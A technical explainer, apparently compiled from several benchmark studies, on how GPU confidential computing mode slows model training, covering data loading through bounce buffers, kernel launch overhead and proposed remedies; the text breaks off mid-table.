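# The performance cost of training and fine-tuning models on GPUs in confidential computing mode

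## What does confidential mode protect during training, and what does it change?

Confidential computing lets people run software on someone else's machine without the machine's operator being able to read the code and data or alter them unnoticed. The software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a space isolated by hardware. Encryption has long protected files on disk and traffic on networks, and confidential computing extends that protection to data in use, meaning data a processor is working on. CPUs had TEEs before GPUs did. In 2023 NVIDIA added one to the H100, a data-centre GPU of its Hopper generation, and its later Blackwell GPUs, including the B200 and B300, also have one.

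On these GPUs, the TEE is a setting called confidential mode, which NVIDIA calls CC mode. It works only with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The training program, its operating system and NVIDIA's GPU driver all run inside that virtual machine. A hospital could use this setup to fine-tune a model on patient records in a rented data centre, and an AI company could train there without exposing its model's weights. The arithmetic takes almost no extra time. Moving data and commands across the protected links does take extra time, and the amount depends on what the training run has to move.

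### The adversary and the trusted parts

Confidential mode is designed to protect against whoever runs the machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues), a security analysis of the H100's confidential mode, assumes an attacker who controls the host's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor (the program that manages the virtual machines). This attacker can also record and tamper with traffic between CPU and GPU, reflash the GPU's firmware, or pull the card out of its slot. NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), has much the same scope. It describes a mode meant to withstand software attacks, replayed messages and basic physical attacks, such as a probe on PCIe, the bus that connects CPU and GPU. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service, which an operator can always cause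 by cutting the power.

The user still has to trust the CPU package, the GPU package with the memory inside it, and the firmware of both. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog) adds NVIDIA's driver to this list, since it runs inside the confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor, the CPU's memory chips and the PCIe bus are untrusted. Before entering any secrets, the user can check the trusted parts by attestation, in which the CPU and the GPU each produce a signed report of their identity, firmware and settings for comparison with known good values. Attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it doesn't slow down individual training steps.

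A physical attack can undermine the protection that buyers get in exchange for slower training. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated a device, built from off-the-shelf parts for under $1,000, that reads all memory traffic inside a server with DDR5 memory (The Hacker News, 2025). They used it to extract cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including, in some cases, the secret attestation keys of fully updated machines. Someone with such a key can run a GPU workload without protection and still pass attestation. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a cloud operator has. NVIDIA's white paper lists interposers on DDR memory among the things that must not leak data, so confidential mode is meant to stop this kind of attack.

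Gu and colleagues also found that an operator can learn some things just by observing the system. The driver encrypts the contents of its management commands to the GPU but leaves most of the metadata readable, and the timing of some transfers reveals their size. The researchers could not fully check the route that carries training data, weights and GPU code because its software is closed source, but they think the route must be encrypted.

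### What the hardware encrypts and what it leaves in the clear

The CPU encrypts the confidential virtual machine's memory. Software and hardware encrypt the data and the contents of most commands that pass between CPU and GPU, but leave some of the metadata unencrypted. Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the traffic between them over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast GPU-to-GPU connection, and through NVSwitch, the switch chips that join the links. Eight-GPU Hopper machines instead use Protected PCIe, a mode that protects CPU-GPU traffic but leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted and treats them as trusted.

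The GPU's cores and its main memory work on plaintext. The memory of an H100 or B200 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of chips in the same package as the processor, and Yang and colleagues state that it is not encrypted. The designers assume that the connections inside the package are too small for an attacker to tap. In confidential mode, the GPU protects the memory's contents through access control, blocking the host from reading the protected region. Published descriptions often get this wrong. Asad and Grunseid (2026), for example, write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that data and weights stay encrypted the entire time, including "in GPU memory", which is not true of the GPUs they tested. One Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, keeps its video memory in separate chips outside the package and does encrypt the traffic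 to them, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025).

Training consists mostly of large matrix multiplications that repeatedly read weights and intermediate results from GPU memory. These reads require no encryption or decryption, so they avoid that overhead.

Confidential mode changes how data moves between the CPU and the GPU. Normally, the GPU reads its input directly from pinned memory, which is host memory locked in place for this purpose. Data in ordinary host memory, known as pageable memory, needs an extra copy first. In confidential mode, the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, pinned or not. Software on the CPU encrypts the data and puts it in a bounce buffer, a piece of shared, unprotected host memory. The GPU's copy engine fetches the data from there, checks it and decrypts it into GPU memory. Results return to the CPU through the same steps in reverse.

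The cipher is AES-GCM, which encrypts each message and attaches a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. It mixes a counter into every message, and the sender and receiver each keep their own count. If the host resends a valid message it recorded earlier, the counts no longer match and the tag check fails.

Confidential mode also protects the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU. To run each function on the GPU, the CPU sends a command called a kernel launch, and every launch takes longer in confidential mode. Programmers can reduce this delay with a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of launches that the CPU replays with one command.

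TEE-IO, a newer set of standards and hardware whose central protocol is TDISP, is meant to remove the bounce buffer by letting the GPU exchange encrypted data directly with the confidential virtual machine. Both the CPU and the GPU must support it. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their B200 system.

Most existing training code runs unchanged, though NVIDIA lists some functions that do not work. For instance, a program cannot pin host memory it has already allocated, and a network card cannot write directly to GPU memory.

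### One training step

A training run repeats the same short cycle, or step, thousands or millions of times. For example, a language model might have 8 billion weights, 32 layers and a width of 4,096 numbers per token, and train on 32,768 tokens per step (eight texts of 4,096 tokens). At two bytes per weight, the model occupies 16 GB.

First the CPU loads a batch. A text batch consists of lists of token numbers and takes up less than 1 MB in total. Image batches are larger, and 256 small images stored as 32-bit numbers take up about 150 MB.

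In the forward pass, the GPU runs the batch through all layers and computes the loss, a number for how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, works back through the layers to find the gradients, which give the direction in which each weight should change. By the usual rule of six operations per weight and token, the whole step needs about 1.6 quadrillion operations, or about three seconds on a GPU that sustains 500 trillion per second. The data stay in GPU memory throughout, while the link from the CPU carries the stream of launches. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), a set of benchmarks from Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models inside TEEs, reports hundreds to thousands of launches per step.

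When training uses several GPUs, they must also exchange data during each step. Under data parallelism, each GPU holds a copy of the model, trains on different examples and shares its gradients with the others through an all-reduce, an operation that gives every GPU the sum of all GPUs' values. This happens once per step, often in chunks while the backward pass is still running. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across the GPUs, which must then combine partial results inside every layer, typically twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In the example, that makes 128 all-reduces per step, and the GPUs must wait for each all-reduce to finish before starting the next part of the layer.

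The optimizer then updates the weights. The common Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight. As long as these stay in GPU memory, the update sends nothing over any link except the commands that launch it. Every few hundred or thousand steps, the program saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and usually of the optimizer's state. The checkpoint leaves the GPU through the CPU. Disk and network are outside the trusted area, so the user's software must encrypt the file again before it leaves the virtual machine.

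All of this describes full fine-tuning, which updates every weight of an already trained model. LoRA, a popular method that uses fewer computing resources, freezes those weights and trains only small added matrices. With rank-16 matrices beside every large weight matrix of the example model, LoRA trains about 42 million numbers instead of 8 billion.

The volumes below are estimates calculated from the model's dimensions. They assume about a kilobyte per launch, two-byte gradients, and GPUs that pass data around in a ring. Each of the eight GPUs processes its own batch of 32,768 tokens under data parallelism, while all eight share one batch of that size under tensor parallelism.

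| What crosses | Link | How often | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | CPU to GPU | Once per run | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Batch of text | CPU to GPU | Every step | Under 1 MB | Under 1 MB |
| Kernel launches | CPU to GPU | Hundreds to thousands per step | A few MB at most | A few MB at most |
| Loss and other readings | GPU to CPU | Every step or every few steps | A few bytes | A few bytes |
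| Gradients, data parallelism on 8 GPUs | GPU to GPU | Once per step | 28 GB sent by each GPU | 0.15 GB sent by each GPU |
| Partial results, tensor parallelism on 8 GPUs | GPU to GPU | 128 times per step | 60 GB sent by each GPU | About 60 GB sent by each GPU |
| Checkpoint, weights only | GPU to CPU | Every few hundred or thousand steps | 16 GB | 0.08 GB |
| Checkpoint with optimizer state | GPU to CPU | Every few hundred or thousand steps | About 96 GB | About 0.5 GB |

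On one GPU with text as input, very little data crosses the protected link in an ordinary training step, but each of the step's thousand or so launches adds its own delay. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the same two slowdowns, slower submission of work and lower CPU-to-GPU bandwidth. That post is about inference (running a finished model), but both also occur in a training step.

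With eight GPUs, most of the traffic shifts to the links between them. LoRA cuts the gradient exchange to about 1/200 of its size, but it doesn't reduce the traffic from tensor parallelism, because the partial results are just as large whether or not a layer's weights are frozen. Similarly, in sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores only a slice of the weights and must collect the missing slices again in every pass, even if they are frozen. So a method that trains only 0.5% of the parameters may still send nearly as much traffic as full fine-tuning.

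### Slowdown factor and throughput loss

Studies of confidential mode report its cost in two ways that are easy to confuse. The slowdown factor is the time a piece of work takes with the mode on, divided by the time with it off; 1.25 means 25% more time. Throughput loss is the share of work per second that disappears. If L is the loss and s the factor, then

s = 1 / (1 − L) and L = 1 − 1 / s.

When the throughput loss is small, run time increases by nearly the same percentage, so a 5% loss multiplies run time by about 1.05. The difference between the two percentages grows with the loss. The largest throughput loss for training in the benchmarks of Verma and Drean is 32.3%, for LoRA fine-tuning of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on eight H200 GPUs. That multiplies run time by 1 / 0.677, or 1.48. A run that took 100 hours without protection would take 148 with it, and would cost 48% more at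 the same hourly rate.

Asad and Grunseid use the label "CC tax" for both measures. In most of their inference results it means lost throughput, though for some, such as a test of the serving program vLLM, they give a slowdown factor. In their training table it means extra time. A training step of a 41-billion-parameter model went from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, which they give as 13%. The equivalent throughput loss is 11.7%, which is the figure to compare with Verma and Drean's.

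In both studies, the comparison run has the GPU's confidential mode and Intel TDX turned off together. The measured difference therefore includes any performance the CPU loses to its own memory encryption and isolation, not just the effect of the GPU setting.

Confidential mode also makes it harder to see where the time goes, because it disables the GPU's performance counters. An attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. Yang and colleagues got around this with a developer setting that keeps the encryption and bounce buffers but turns the counters back on. Asad and Grunseid found that the standard CUDA event timers could return negative durations, so they used wall-clock throughput and a clock register on the GPU instead.

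## When does loading data become the bottleneck?

Every batch of training data has to be copied from the CPU to the GPU, which takes between 1.3 and 15 times as long in confidential mode as it normally does, depending on the machine and on the kind of memory the data start in. The delay matters a lot for a model that needs large inputs and does little arithmetic on each of them, but hardly at all for language models, because text takes up so little space.

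### The path from CPU to GPU

A new batch starts out in the confidential virtual machine's private memory, which the GPU can't read. Disks and network cards can't read it either, but as Gu and colleagues point out, those devices only deliver data and can do so in encrypted form. A GPU has to compute on the data, so it needs the data in plaintext after the transfer.

The data therefore go through the bounce buffer. Yang and colleagues found that, for a copy to an H100, a CPU core first encrypts the data in software, using OpenSSL and the CPU's AES instructions, then copies the result into the buffer for the GPU to fetch and decrypt. Large transfers go through in small pieces. Asad and Grunseid traced about 8.4 GiB of data copied back from a B200 and counted 17,505 decryption calls of roughly 517 KB each, which matches the size of the bounce buffer on their system.

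Encryption on the CPU is the slowest step. Yang and colleagues measured a peak of 3.03 GB/s for the whole copy, while one core of the same CPU can encrypt at 3.36 GB/s when it does nothing else. They suspect that context switches and the extra copying explain the difference. The PCIe 5.0 link could carry about 63 GB/s in each direction, so most of its capacity goes unused.

Asad and Grunseid copied data to the GPU at 10.2 GB/s with one thread on their B200 machine, where one core can encrypt at 13.9 GB/s. The speed was the same with four threads, then fell to 7.8 GB/s with eight and 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. Extra threads didn't help because the driver handles each GPU's secure session on a single core. A machine with eight GPUs has eight sessions, so it can use eight cores for encryption.

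The threefold difference between the H100 and B200 results probably comes from the CPUs. Yang and colleagues fixed their Xeon at 2.1 GHz and turned off its automatic boost. Asad and Grunseid used a newer Xeon and confirmed that their software used vector instructions that encrypt several blocks at once.

In a passage on traffic between GPUs, the same paper reports a much lower speed for copies from CPU to GPU: 3.5 GB/s in confidential mode, compared with 51.6 GB/s without it. It doesn't reconcile the 3.5 GB/s with the 10 GB/s it reports elsewhere. The 3.5 GB/s figure appears beside tests on four GPUs, while the 10 GB/s figure comes from a single GPU, which may explain the difference. For planning, it's safest to treat the two as a range.

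Verma and Drean found a similar spread on a B300. Copies from pinned memory fell from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s, and copies from pageable memory fell from 19.2 to 15.0 GB/s. The 15.0 GB/s is more than the 13.9 GB/s that one core of the B200 machine can encrypt, even though both teams used the same driver version. Either the B300 machine has a faster CPU, or the pageable path uses more than one core.

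### Pinned memory and the SWIOTLB buffer

Programmers usually pin the memory that holds the next batch, often through an option in PyTorch's data loader. In Verma and Drean's test, pinning nearly tripled the copying speed outside confidential mode.

The three studies differ on what pinning memory does in confidential mode. On the H100, Yang and colleagues found almost no difference between pinned and pageable memory, and concluded that the driver silently replaces pinned memory with unified virtual memory, a CUDA feature that moves pages between CPU and GPU on demand. On the B300, Verma and Drean found pinned memory clearly slower than pageable memory, and they report nearly the same large slowdown on Hopper. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential virtual machines on their B200 system don't support pinned buffers, so a program gains nothing by requesting them.

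Verma and Drean say that only NVIDIA can explain why the pinned path is slow, and guess that nobody has optimized it. The paging that Yang and colleagues describe may partly explain the slowness. If it moves data in smaller pieces, each piece incurs the cipher's fixed setup time, which Asad and Grunseid put at 3 to 6 microseconds. In their tests, transfers reached only 1.86 GB/s at 64 KB and 0.13 GB/s at 4 KB.

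The disagreement probably matters little to someone running a training job, because none of the three found that pinning helps in confidential mode. On a B300, it could make loading almost four times slower. The sensible approach is to turn pinning off, measure, and keep whichever setting is faster.

NVIDIA's driver manages its own bounce buffers for GPU traffic instead of using SWIOTLB, Linux's general-purpose one, at least in the driver version Asad and Grunseid tested. They watched the kernel's tracing hook for SWIOTLB and saw it fire for disk and network traffic but never for the GPU. Yang and colleagues likewise found the driver allocating shared memory through a different kernel interface. Verma and Drean name SWIOTLB as an example of the staging area for GPU traffic, but Asad and Grunseid's direct observation is better evidence for the version they tested.

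Enlarging SWIOTLB, which administrators can do when they start the virtual machine, shouldn't speed up copies to the GPU, but it could still help get data into the virtual machine. *CVM-Store* (2026), a paper on storage for confidential virtual machines, describes how data from a disk also pass through a shared buffer, from which the virtual machine copies and decrypts them. A training example that starts on disk therefore goes through two bounce buffers before it reaches the GPU.

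### A batch of images and a batch of text

ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs. Training programs usually crop each one to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Stored as 32-bit numbers, one image takes up 602,112 bytes, and a batch of 1,024 takes up about 617 MB. A batch of a million text tokens, at eight bytes per token, takes up 8 MB. Dividing these sizes by the measured speeds gives the following copying times:

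| System | Speed | 1,024 images | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, confidential (Yang and colleagues) | 3.03 GB/s | 203 ms | 2.6 ms |
| B200, confidential, lower figure (Asad and Grunseid) | 3.5 GB/s | 176 ms | 2.3 ms |
| B200, confidential, higher figure (Asad and Grunseid) | 10 GB/s | 62 ms | 0.8 ms |
| B300, confidential, pinned (Verma and Drean) | 4–11 GB/s | 56–154 ms | 0.7–2.0 ms |
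| B300, confidential, pageable (Verma and Drean) | 15.0 GB/s | 41 ms | 0.5 ms |
| B200, unprotected (Asad and Grunseid) | 51.6 GB/s | 12 ms | 0.2 ms |

Whether these copy times matter depends on how long the GPU spends computing. Training a model with 8 billion weights on a million tokens takes about 96 seconds if the GPU sustains 500 trillion operations per second. Even the slowest copy in the table adds 0.003% to that.

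Loading images can noticeably slow training. In *Fastrack*, Wang, Rajat and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on an H100. Their figures imply about 35.5 ms of computing for 64 images, or 568 ms for 1,024. If the GPU waits for each batch to arrive before it starts computing, a 1,024-image step takes 771 ms with a copy speed of 3.03 GB/s, compared with 580 ms at the unprotected speed, a slowdown factor of 1.33. At 10 GB/s the factor would be 1.09.

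The GPU doesn't have to wait, however. A program can copy the next batch while the GPU works on the current one. With perfect overlap, a step takes as long as the slower of the two activities:

step time = max(copying time, computing time)

If copying and computing don't overlap, a training step takes the sum of their times. Loading counts as the bottleneck here once copying takes longer than computing. For ResNet-50, it doesn't even at 3.03 GB/s, where copying takes 203 ms and computing takes 568 ms. With a much faster GPU or a much smaller model, copying could take longer.

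Overlapping data copying with computation is harder in confidential mode. Yang and colleagues tested this with artificial GPU functions that ran for either 1 ms or 100 ms while the program copied 512 MB or 1 GB in up to 64 parallel streams. Adding streams helped less with confidential mode on than with it off, and the short functions hid less of the copying than the long ones. Verma and Drean found a related problem with copies in the other direction. A program can normally request a copy and continue with other work, but in confidential mode the request can block until the copy finishes. If the blocked thread also launches the GPU's work, the GPU runs out of work. Developers of inference software have solved this by moving the copy to a separate worker thread, and a training program can do the same with its data loader.

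Another option is to send less data. Photographs use one byte per colour value until the program converts them to 32-bit numbers. If the GPU does the conversion, the batch shrinks from 617 MB to 154 MB and the H100 copy takes 51 ms instead of 203 ms. Compressed JPEG files are even smaller, at about 112 KiB per image according to Wang and colleagues, but the GPU then has to decode them too.

### Fastrack and its three remedies

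Some models spend far less time computing on each byte than ResNet-50 does. Wang and colleagues also trained GraphSAGE, a small network that classifies products from a graph of which ones people buy together, and a two-tower network, a recommender that scores how well a user and an item match. GraphSAGE has only three layers, so it finishes computing quickly and then needs more data.

The columns labelled "NVIDIA CC" in the paper's tables come from an emulation of NVIDIA's confidential mode, not from the mode itself. NVIDIA has not published how its GPUs carry out the decryption, so Wang and colleagues built their own version of the protocol, which encrypts with OpenSSL on the CPU and decrypts with custom functions on the H100. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), a later study of training on several GPUs, describes Fastrack simply as an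 investigation of an H100 with confidential mode enabled, but that is true of only part of Fastrack's work.

These are the emulation's times per batch in training. The computing time is the total minus the copying time:

| Model | Total, unprotected | Total, emulated | Slowdown factor | Copying, unprotected | Copying, emulated | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.84 ms | 39.49 ms | 1.10 | 0.31 ms | 3.96 ms | 35.5 ms |
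| GraphSAGE | 8.66 ms | 39.16 ms | 4.52 | 2.10 ms | 32.6 ms | 6.6 ms |
| Two-tower | 35.55 ms | 84.96 ms | 2.39 | 2.19 ms | 51.43 ms | 33.5 ms |

In the emulation, the added training time ranges from 10% for ResNet-50 to 352% for GraphSAGE. The abstract gives the range as "10%-455% slower", but the upper figure is based on GraphSAGE's total time, which is about 452% of the baseline, rather than on the added time. The same error appears in the introduction, where the two-tower network's overhead is given as 238.9% when the added time is 139%.

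Nearly all the time that confidential computing mode adds to a step is spent copying data while the GPU waits. The copy and the whole step each take 30.5 ms longer for GraphSAGE and 3.65 ms longer for ResNet-50. For the two-tower network, the copy takes 49.2 ms longer and the step 49.4 ms longer.

With perfect overlap, the slowdown for ResNet-50 would disappear, since 4 ms of copying fits within 35.5 ms of computing. For the other two models, copying would still take longer than computing because the CPU can't encrypt data as fast as the GPU processes it. The two-tower network would take 51.4 ms per batch and GraphSAGE 32.6 ms, compared with 33.5 and 6.6 ms in an unprotected run with perfect overlap. The slowdown factor would therefore fall to 1.5 for the two-tower network but rise slightly, to 5.0, for GraphSAGE.

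Wang and colleagues propose three changes to the protocol. The first removes the CPU's encryption step. Data owners normally encrypt their data for the confidential virtual machine, which decrypts it and re-encrypts it for the GPU. In Fastrack, the owner and the GPU agree on a shared key, so the virtual machine can put the encrypted data straight into the bounce buffer. The GPU then has to do any cropping or other data preparation. This change cut training time by 5.9% for ResNet-50 and by considerably more for the other two models.

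The second change speeds up the check for tampering. To compute its tag, AES-GCM goes through the encrypted blocks C₁, C₂, … in order and combines each with the result so far:

Yᵢ = (Yᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Cᵢ) · H

Here ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit, and H is a secret value derived from the key. Each result depends on the one before, so the GPU can make little use of its thousands of cores. Fastrack splits each training example, such as an image, into up to 16 pieces, each with its own tag and sequence number. The GPU can then check the pieces in parallel, which made this step 5 to 15 times faster. Splitting the examples increased the amount of data by only about 0.5%.

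The original calculation can run in parallel, although Wang and colleagues call it inherently sequential. It is a sum of blocks multiplied by powers of H, so a program that computes those powers in advance can work on many blocks at once. Some of the 13.4 ms per batch that this check took for GraphSAGE may therefore reflect how Wang and colleagues wrote their baseline, and NVIDIA's own implementation may not have that overhead.

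The third change uses the time the GPU spends waiting for data. AES-GCM encrypts data by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits generated from the key and a counter. The GPU can generate the same stream before the data arrives, so decryption then takes a single quick operation. Fastrack also lets the GPU start training on a batch before it has finished checking the tag, but holds back the resulting gradients and discards them if the check fails.

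With all three changes, training time fell by 8.8% for ResNet-50, 72.5% for GraphSAGE and 55.7% for the two-tower network, compared with the emulated baseline. ResNet-50 then ran as fast as it did without protection, the two-tower network was 2.7% slower and GraphSAGE 24.2% slower.

Wang and colleagues also ran the models on the same H100 with NVIDIA's actual confidential mode, but show the results only in a bar chart. They report that Fastrack was faster than this mode for all three models. This implies that the actual mode slowed GraphSAGE by more than 24%, though the slowdown could be far less than the 352% under emulation.

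Users can't simply install these improvements. Researchers built them outside NVIDIA's system, and Yang and colleagues note that it remains unclear how to integrate them. For datasets as small as the ones in these tests, an easier fix is to copy the whole dataset to the GPU once and select batches there, which would eliminate almost all later loading. The product graph that GraphSAGE trained on has about 2.4 million entries with 100 numbers each, or roughly 1 GB, while an H100 has at least 80 GB of memory. The losses are harder to avoid when the dataset is too large for GPU memory.

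### Moving the encryption into hardware

TEE-IO addresses the underlying problem that a CPU core has to encrypt everything in software. It relies on several standards. The virtual machine uses SPDM to check a device's identity and agree on keys with it. Under IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), hardware at both ends of the PCIe link encrypts and decrypts the traffic. TDISP sets the rules for how a virtual machine accepts a device into its trusted area and lets it read private memory.

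Asad and Grunseid expect pinned memory to become useful again once TEE-IO removes the software encryption and the bounce buffer. In the best case, where a B200 regains its full unprotected speed of 51.6 GB/s, copying the batch of 1,024 images would take a calculated 12 ms instead of 62 to 176 ms. TEE-IO would not speed up traffic between GPUs, which uses other links.

An AI chip with encryption hardware in its data path existed before NVIDIA's confidential GPUs did. In *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*, Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2022) added encryption engines to the GC200, an AI processor from the British company Graphcore. They designed the engines to keep up with the chip's PCIe link at 32 GB/s, counting both directions. The engines and the other security features together took up less than 1% of the chip. The design doesn't need a confidential virtual machine,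 because the compiler fixes every data transfer in advance. The chip can therefore check that each piece of encrypted data is the one due next and detect if the host swaps or replays one.

The paper reports tests of a prototype on image classifiers of three sizes. Training the largest, ResNet-110, took 1,123 seconds with protection and 1,089 without, a 3% slowdown. The smallest model had a throughput overhead of 58%, so the abstract's figure of "less than 5%" doesn't hold for every model tested. Nearly all of the overhead came from the time the prototype's firmware took to set up the encryption engines, while the encrypted transfers accounted for only 1.3% of it.

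This is encouraging for TEE-IO, but the test put very little load on the link. The training data was CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each only 32 by 32 pixels. Even if the program sent every colour value as a 32-bit number, the ResNet-110 run would have needed only about 36 MB/s, roughly a thousandth of what the engines can handle. The experiment also used a single processor on a development board at reduced clock speed. It showed that the approach works in real silicon, but a model like GraphSAGE would have been a much harder test.

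In 2022, Vaswani and colleagues expected devices with standard PCIe encryption to start appearing within a few years. By late 2026, the necessary hardware and software are arriving slowly. Gu and colleagues could not use trusted I/O on their H100 system. Intel is adding trusted I/O as it phases out SGX, its older technology for protecting individual programs, in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. In June, Verma and Drean were still waiting for support in the Linux kernel and the rest of the software. *CVM-Store*, from October, describes TDISP as "not yet widely commercially available". Yang and colleagues note that adopting it means replacing hardware, which may be expensive. Anyone renting a confidential GPU today should therefore expect data to pass through the bounce buffer, and should ask the provider for a measured copying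 speed before training on large images or video.

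## Why do small training steps lose more than large ones?

In confidential mode, each kernel launch takes about the same extra time whether the kernel runs for ten microseconds or ten milliseconds. A training step on a small batch is shorter than a step on a large one but needs about as many launches, so the delay makes up a larger share of it. When Yang and colleagues trained image classifiers on an H100, the average throughput loss was 24% with 64 images per batch and 7.3% with 1,024.

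### What a launch costs

Three teams have timed launches with confidential mode on and off:

| System | What the team timed | Mode off | Mode on | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Yang and colleagues) | The CPU's launch call, averaged over many programs | – | – | 1.42 |
| H200 (Verma and Drean) | One launch in a continuous stream | – | – | About 2.0 |
| One B200 (Asad and Grunseid) | One launch | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | 4.55 |
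| Eight B200s (Asad and Grunseid) | One launch | – | About 31 µs | – |
| B300 (Verma and Drean) | One launch in a continuous stream | 7.4 µs | 26 µs | 3.5 |
| B300 (Verma and Drean) | One launch, then waiting for the result | 14 µs | 55 µs | 3.9 |

The B200's launch time without confidential computing is normal. *Theodosian* (2025), a paper on speeding up calculations on encrypted data, puts an ordinary launch at roughly 2 to 5 µs. Asad and Grunseid label the change on one B200 "3.5×", but that is the added time divided by the original time, so the whole launch takes about 4.5 times as long with confidential computing on.

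The low H100 average isn't directly comparable with the other figures because Yang and colleagues timed only the call on the CPU, in programs that ranged from a couple of launches to more than a thousand. The factor also varied widely, reaching 5.31 in a program with ten launches.

On Blackwell, launches take longer when the virtual machine has several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 µs per launch in an eight-GPU partition, though they don't make clear whether that is the total launch time or only the added time. They advise treating their single-GPU figure of 12 extra µs as a minimum. Verma and Drean also found that the overhead doubled when they went from one Blackwell GPU to several, which they can't explain. On Hopper, it stayed about the same.

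Synchronization, where the CPU waits for the GPU to finish, by itself takes almost no longer in confidential computing mode. Asad and Grunseid timed a bare synchronization at 1.62 µs with the mode off and 1.67 µs with it on. But a program that waits after every launch can't prepare the next one while the GPU works, so each launch adds its full delay to the running time. That is probably why the mode added 41 µs in the launch-and-wait test on the B300, but only about 19 µs to a launch in a continuous stream.

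### Where the extra time might come from

The three teams offer different explanations. Yang and colleagues blame hypercalls, which are calls from the virtual machine to the hypervisor. Under TDX, these pass through an extra layer of trusted Intel software, which can raise a call's latency by more than 470%, according to an earlier study they cite. The team profiled a single launch and found about 52 entries in its call stack, compared with 37 without confidential mode. The extra entries included functions that allocate a bounce buffer and convert private memory to shared memory.

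Hypercalls probably explain the overhead of a kernel's first launch better than that of later launches. A driver has little reason to allocate a new buffer for every launch, and in another test by the same team, the first launch of each new kernel took much longer than the ones after it. Hypercalls also don't explain why the overhead doubles on Blackwell with several GPUs but not on Hopper, since Verma and Drean used TDX on both.

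Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown to an encrypted command channel between the driver and the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor that manages the GPU. Their traces of CPU system calls showed traffic on this channel. They also cite Gu and colleagues in support, but Gu and colleagues didn't time kernel launches, and some of their findings count against this explanation. They found that the GSP communicates only with the part of NVIDIA's driver that runs in the operating system's kernel. Ordinary launches come from a different part, which runs in the user's program and contacts the kernel part mainly at startup, when it sets up channels, and when it frees memory.

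Gu and colleagues speculate that kernel launches go through another security processor on the GPU, called SEC2. A launch has to carry the kernel's arguments and a description of how to run it, including the number of threads and the location of the code. Normally the CPU writes these directly to where the GPU can read them. In confidential mode, the driver presumably encrypts them and puts them in a staging buffer, and SEC2 then fetches, checks and decrypts them.

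The open-source driver for unified memory uses a similar process. It encrypts both the commands and a second, short list of commands that will start them. One channel on the GPU decrypts and runs the short list, which decrypts and starts the actual work. A partner channel then resets the first for its next job, and encrypted signals report progress to the CPU. If CUDA launches work in a similar way, each launch sets off a chain of small operations.

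That would fit the third explanation. Verma and Drean report that most of the launch overhead comes from setup before the encryption. A rough calculation supports this. If a launch carries about a kilobyte, a CPU core that encrypts 13.9 GB/s needs only 0.07 µs to encrypt it. The cipher's fixed setup time of 3 to 6 µs could account for a quarter to a half of Asad and Grunseid's 12 extra microseconds. The rest is unexplained, and probably only NVIDIA can explain it.

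### A model of where the time goes

A slower launch doesn't necessarily mean a slower training step, because the CPU can issue launches while the GPU is still working on earlier ones. Yang and colleagues capture this in a formula for a program's total running time, P:

P = (1 − α) · T_mem + Σ (KLO + LQT) + Σ (1 − βᵢ) · (KET + KQT) + T_other

The sums run over all kernels. The table explains each term and gives its average change on their H100:

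| Term | Meaning | Change in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| T_mem | Copying data, mainly between CPU and GPU | 5.80 times as long |
| KLO | Kernel launch overhead, the time the CPU spends on a launch | 1.42 times |
| LQT | Launch queuing time, the gap before the next launch | 1.43 times |
| KET | Kernel execution time on the GPU | 0.48% longer |
| KQT | Kernel queuing time, between a launch and the start of its kernel | 2.32 times |
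| T_other | Allocating and freeing memory, and any waiting that nothing else hides | Allocating GPU memory 5.67 times, freeing it 10.54 times |

The figure for kernel execution excludes programs that use unified memory, which can become far slower. Memory allocation affects training less than you would expect from its slowdown factor, because PyTorch and similar frameworks keep freed GPU memory and reuse it in later steps.

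The two overlap factors, α and βᵢ, run from 0 to 1. The factor α is 0 when the program does nothing else while it copies data, and 1 when other work hides the copying completely. Each kernel has its own βᵢ, the share of its time that overlaps with other operations such as later launches. The formula counts launch time in full and subtracts the part of the kernel time that overlaps with it, so no period is counted twice.

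What matters for a long series of launches is the kernel-to-launch ratio:

KLR = KET / (KLO + LQT)

When the ratio is high, the CPU launches kernels faster than the GPU finishes them, so launches can become several times slower without delaying anything. The GPU sits idle between kernels when the ratio is low, because it finishes each one before the next arrives. βᵢ then approaches 1, and the launches determine the total time. This happened in two of the test programs, a clustering program with 1,611 launches and a 3D convolution that launched the same short kernel 254 times.

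For a training step that involves little copying and no waiting, the formula simplifies to roughly

step time = max(total launch time, total kernel time)

### Ten thousand launches

Suppose a step has 10,000 launches and each takes 12 µs longer in confidential mode. That adds 0.12 seconds of work for the CPU. The effect depends on how long the step is and on whether the GPU has to wait:

| | 0.5-second step | 14-second step |
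|---|---|---|
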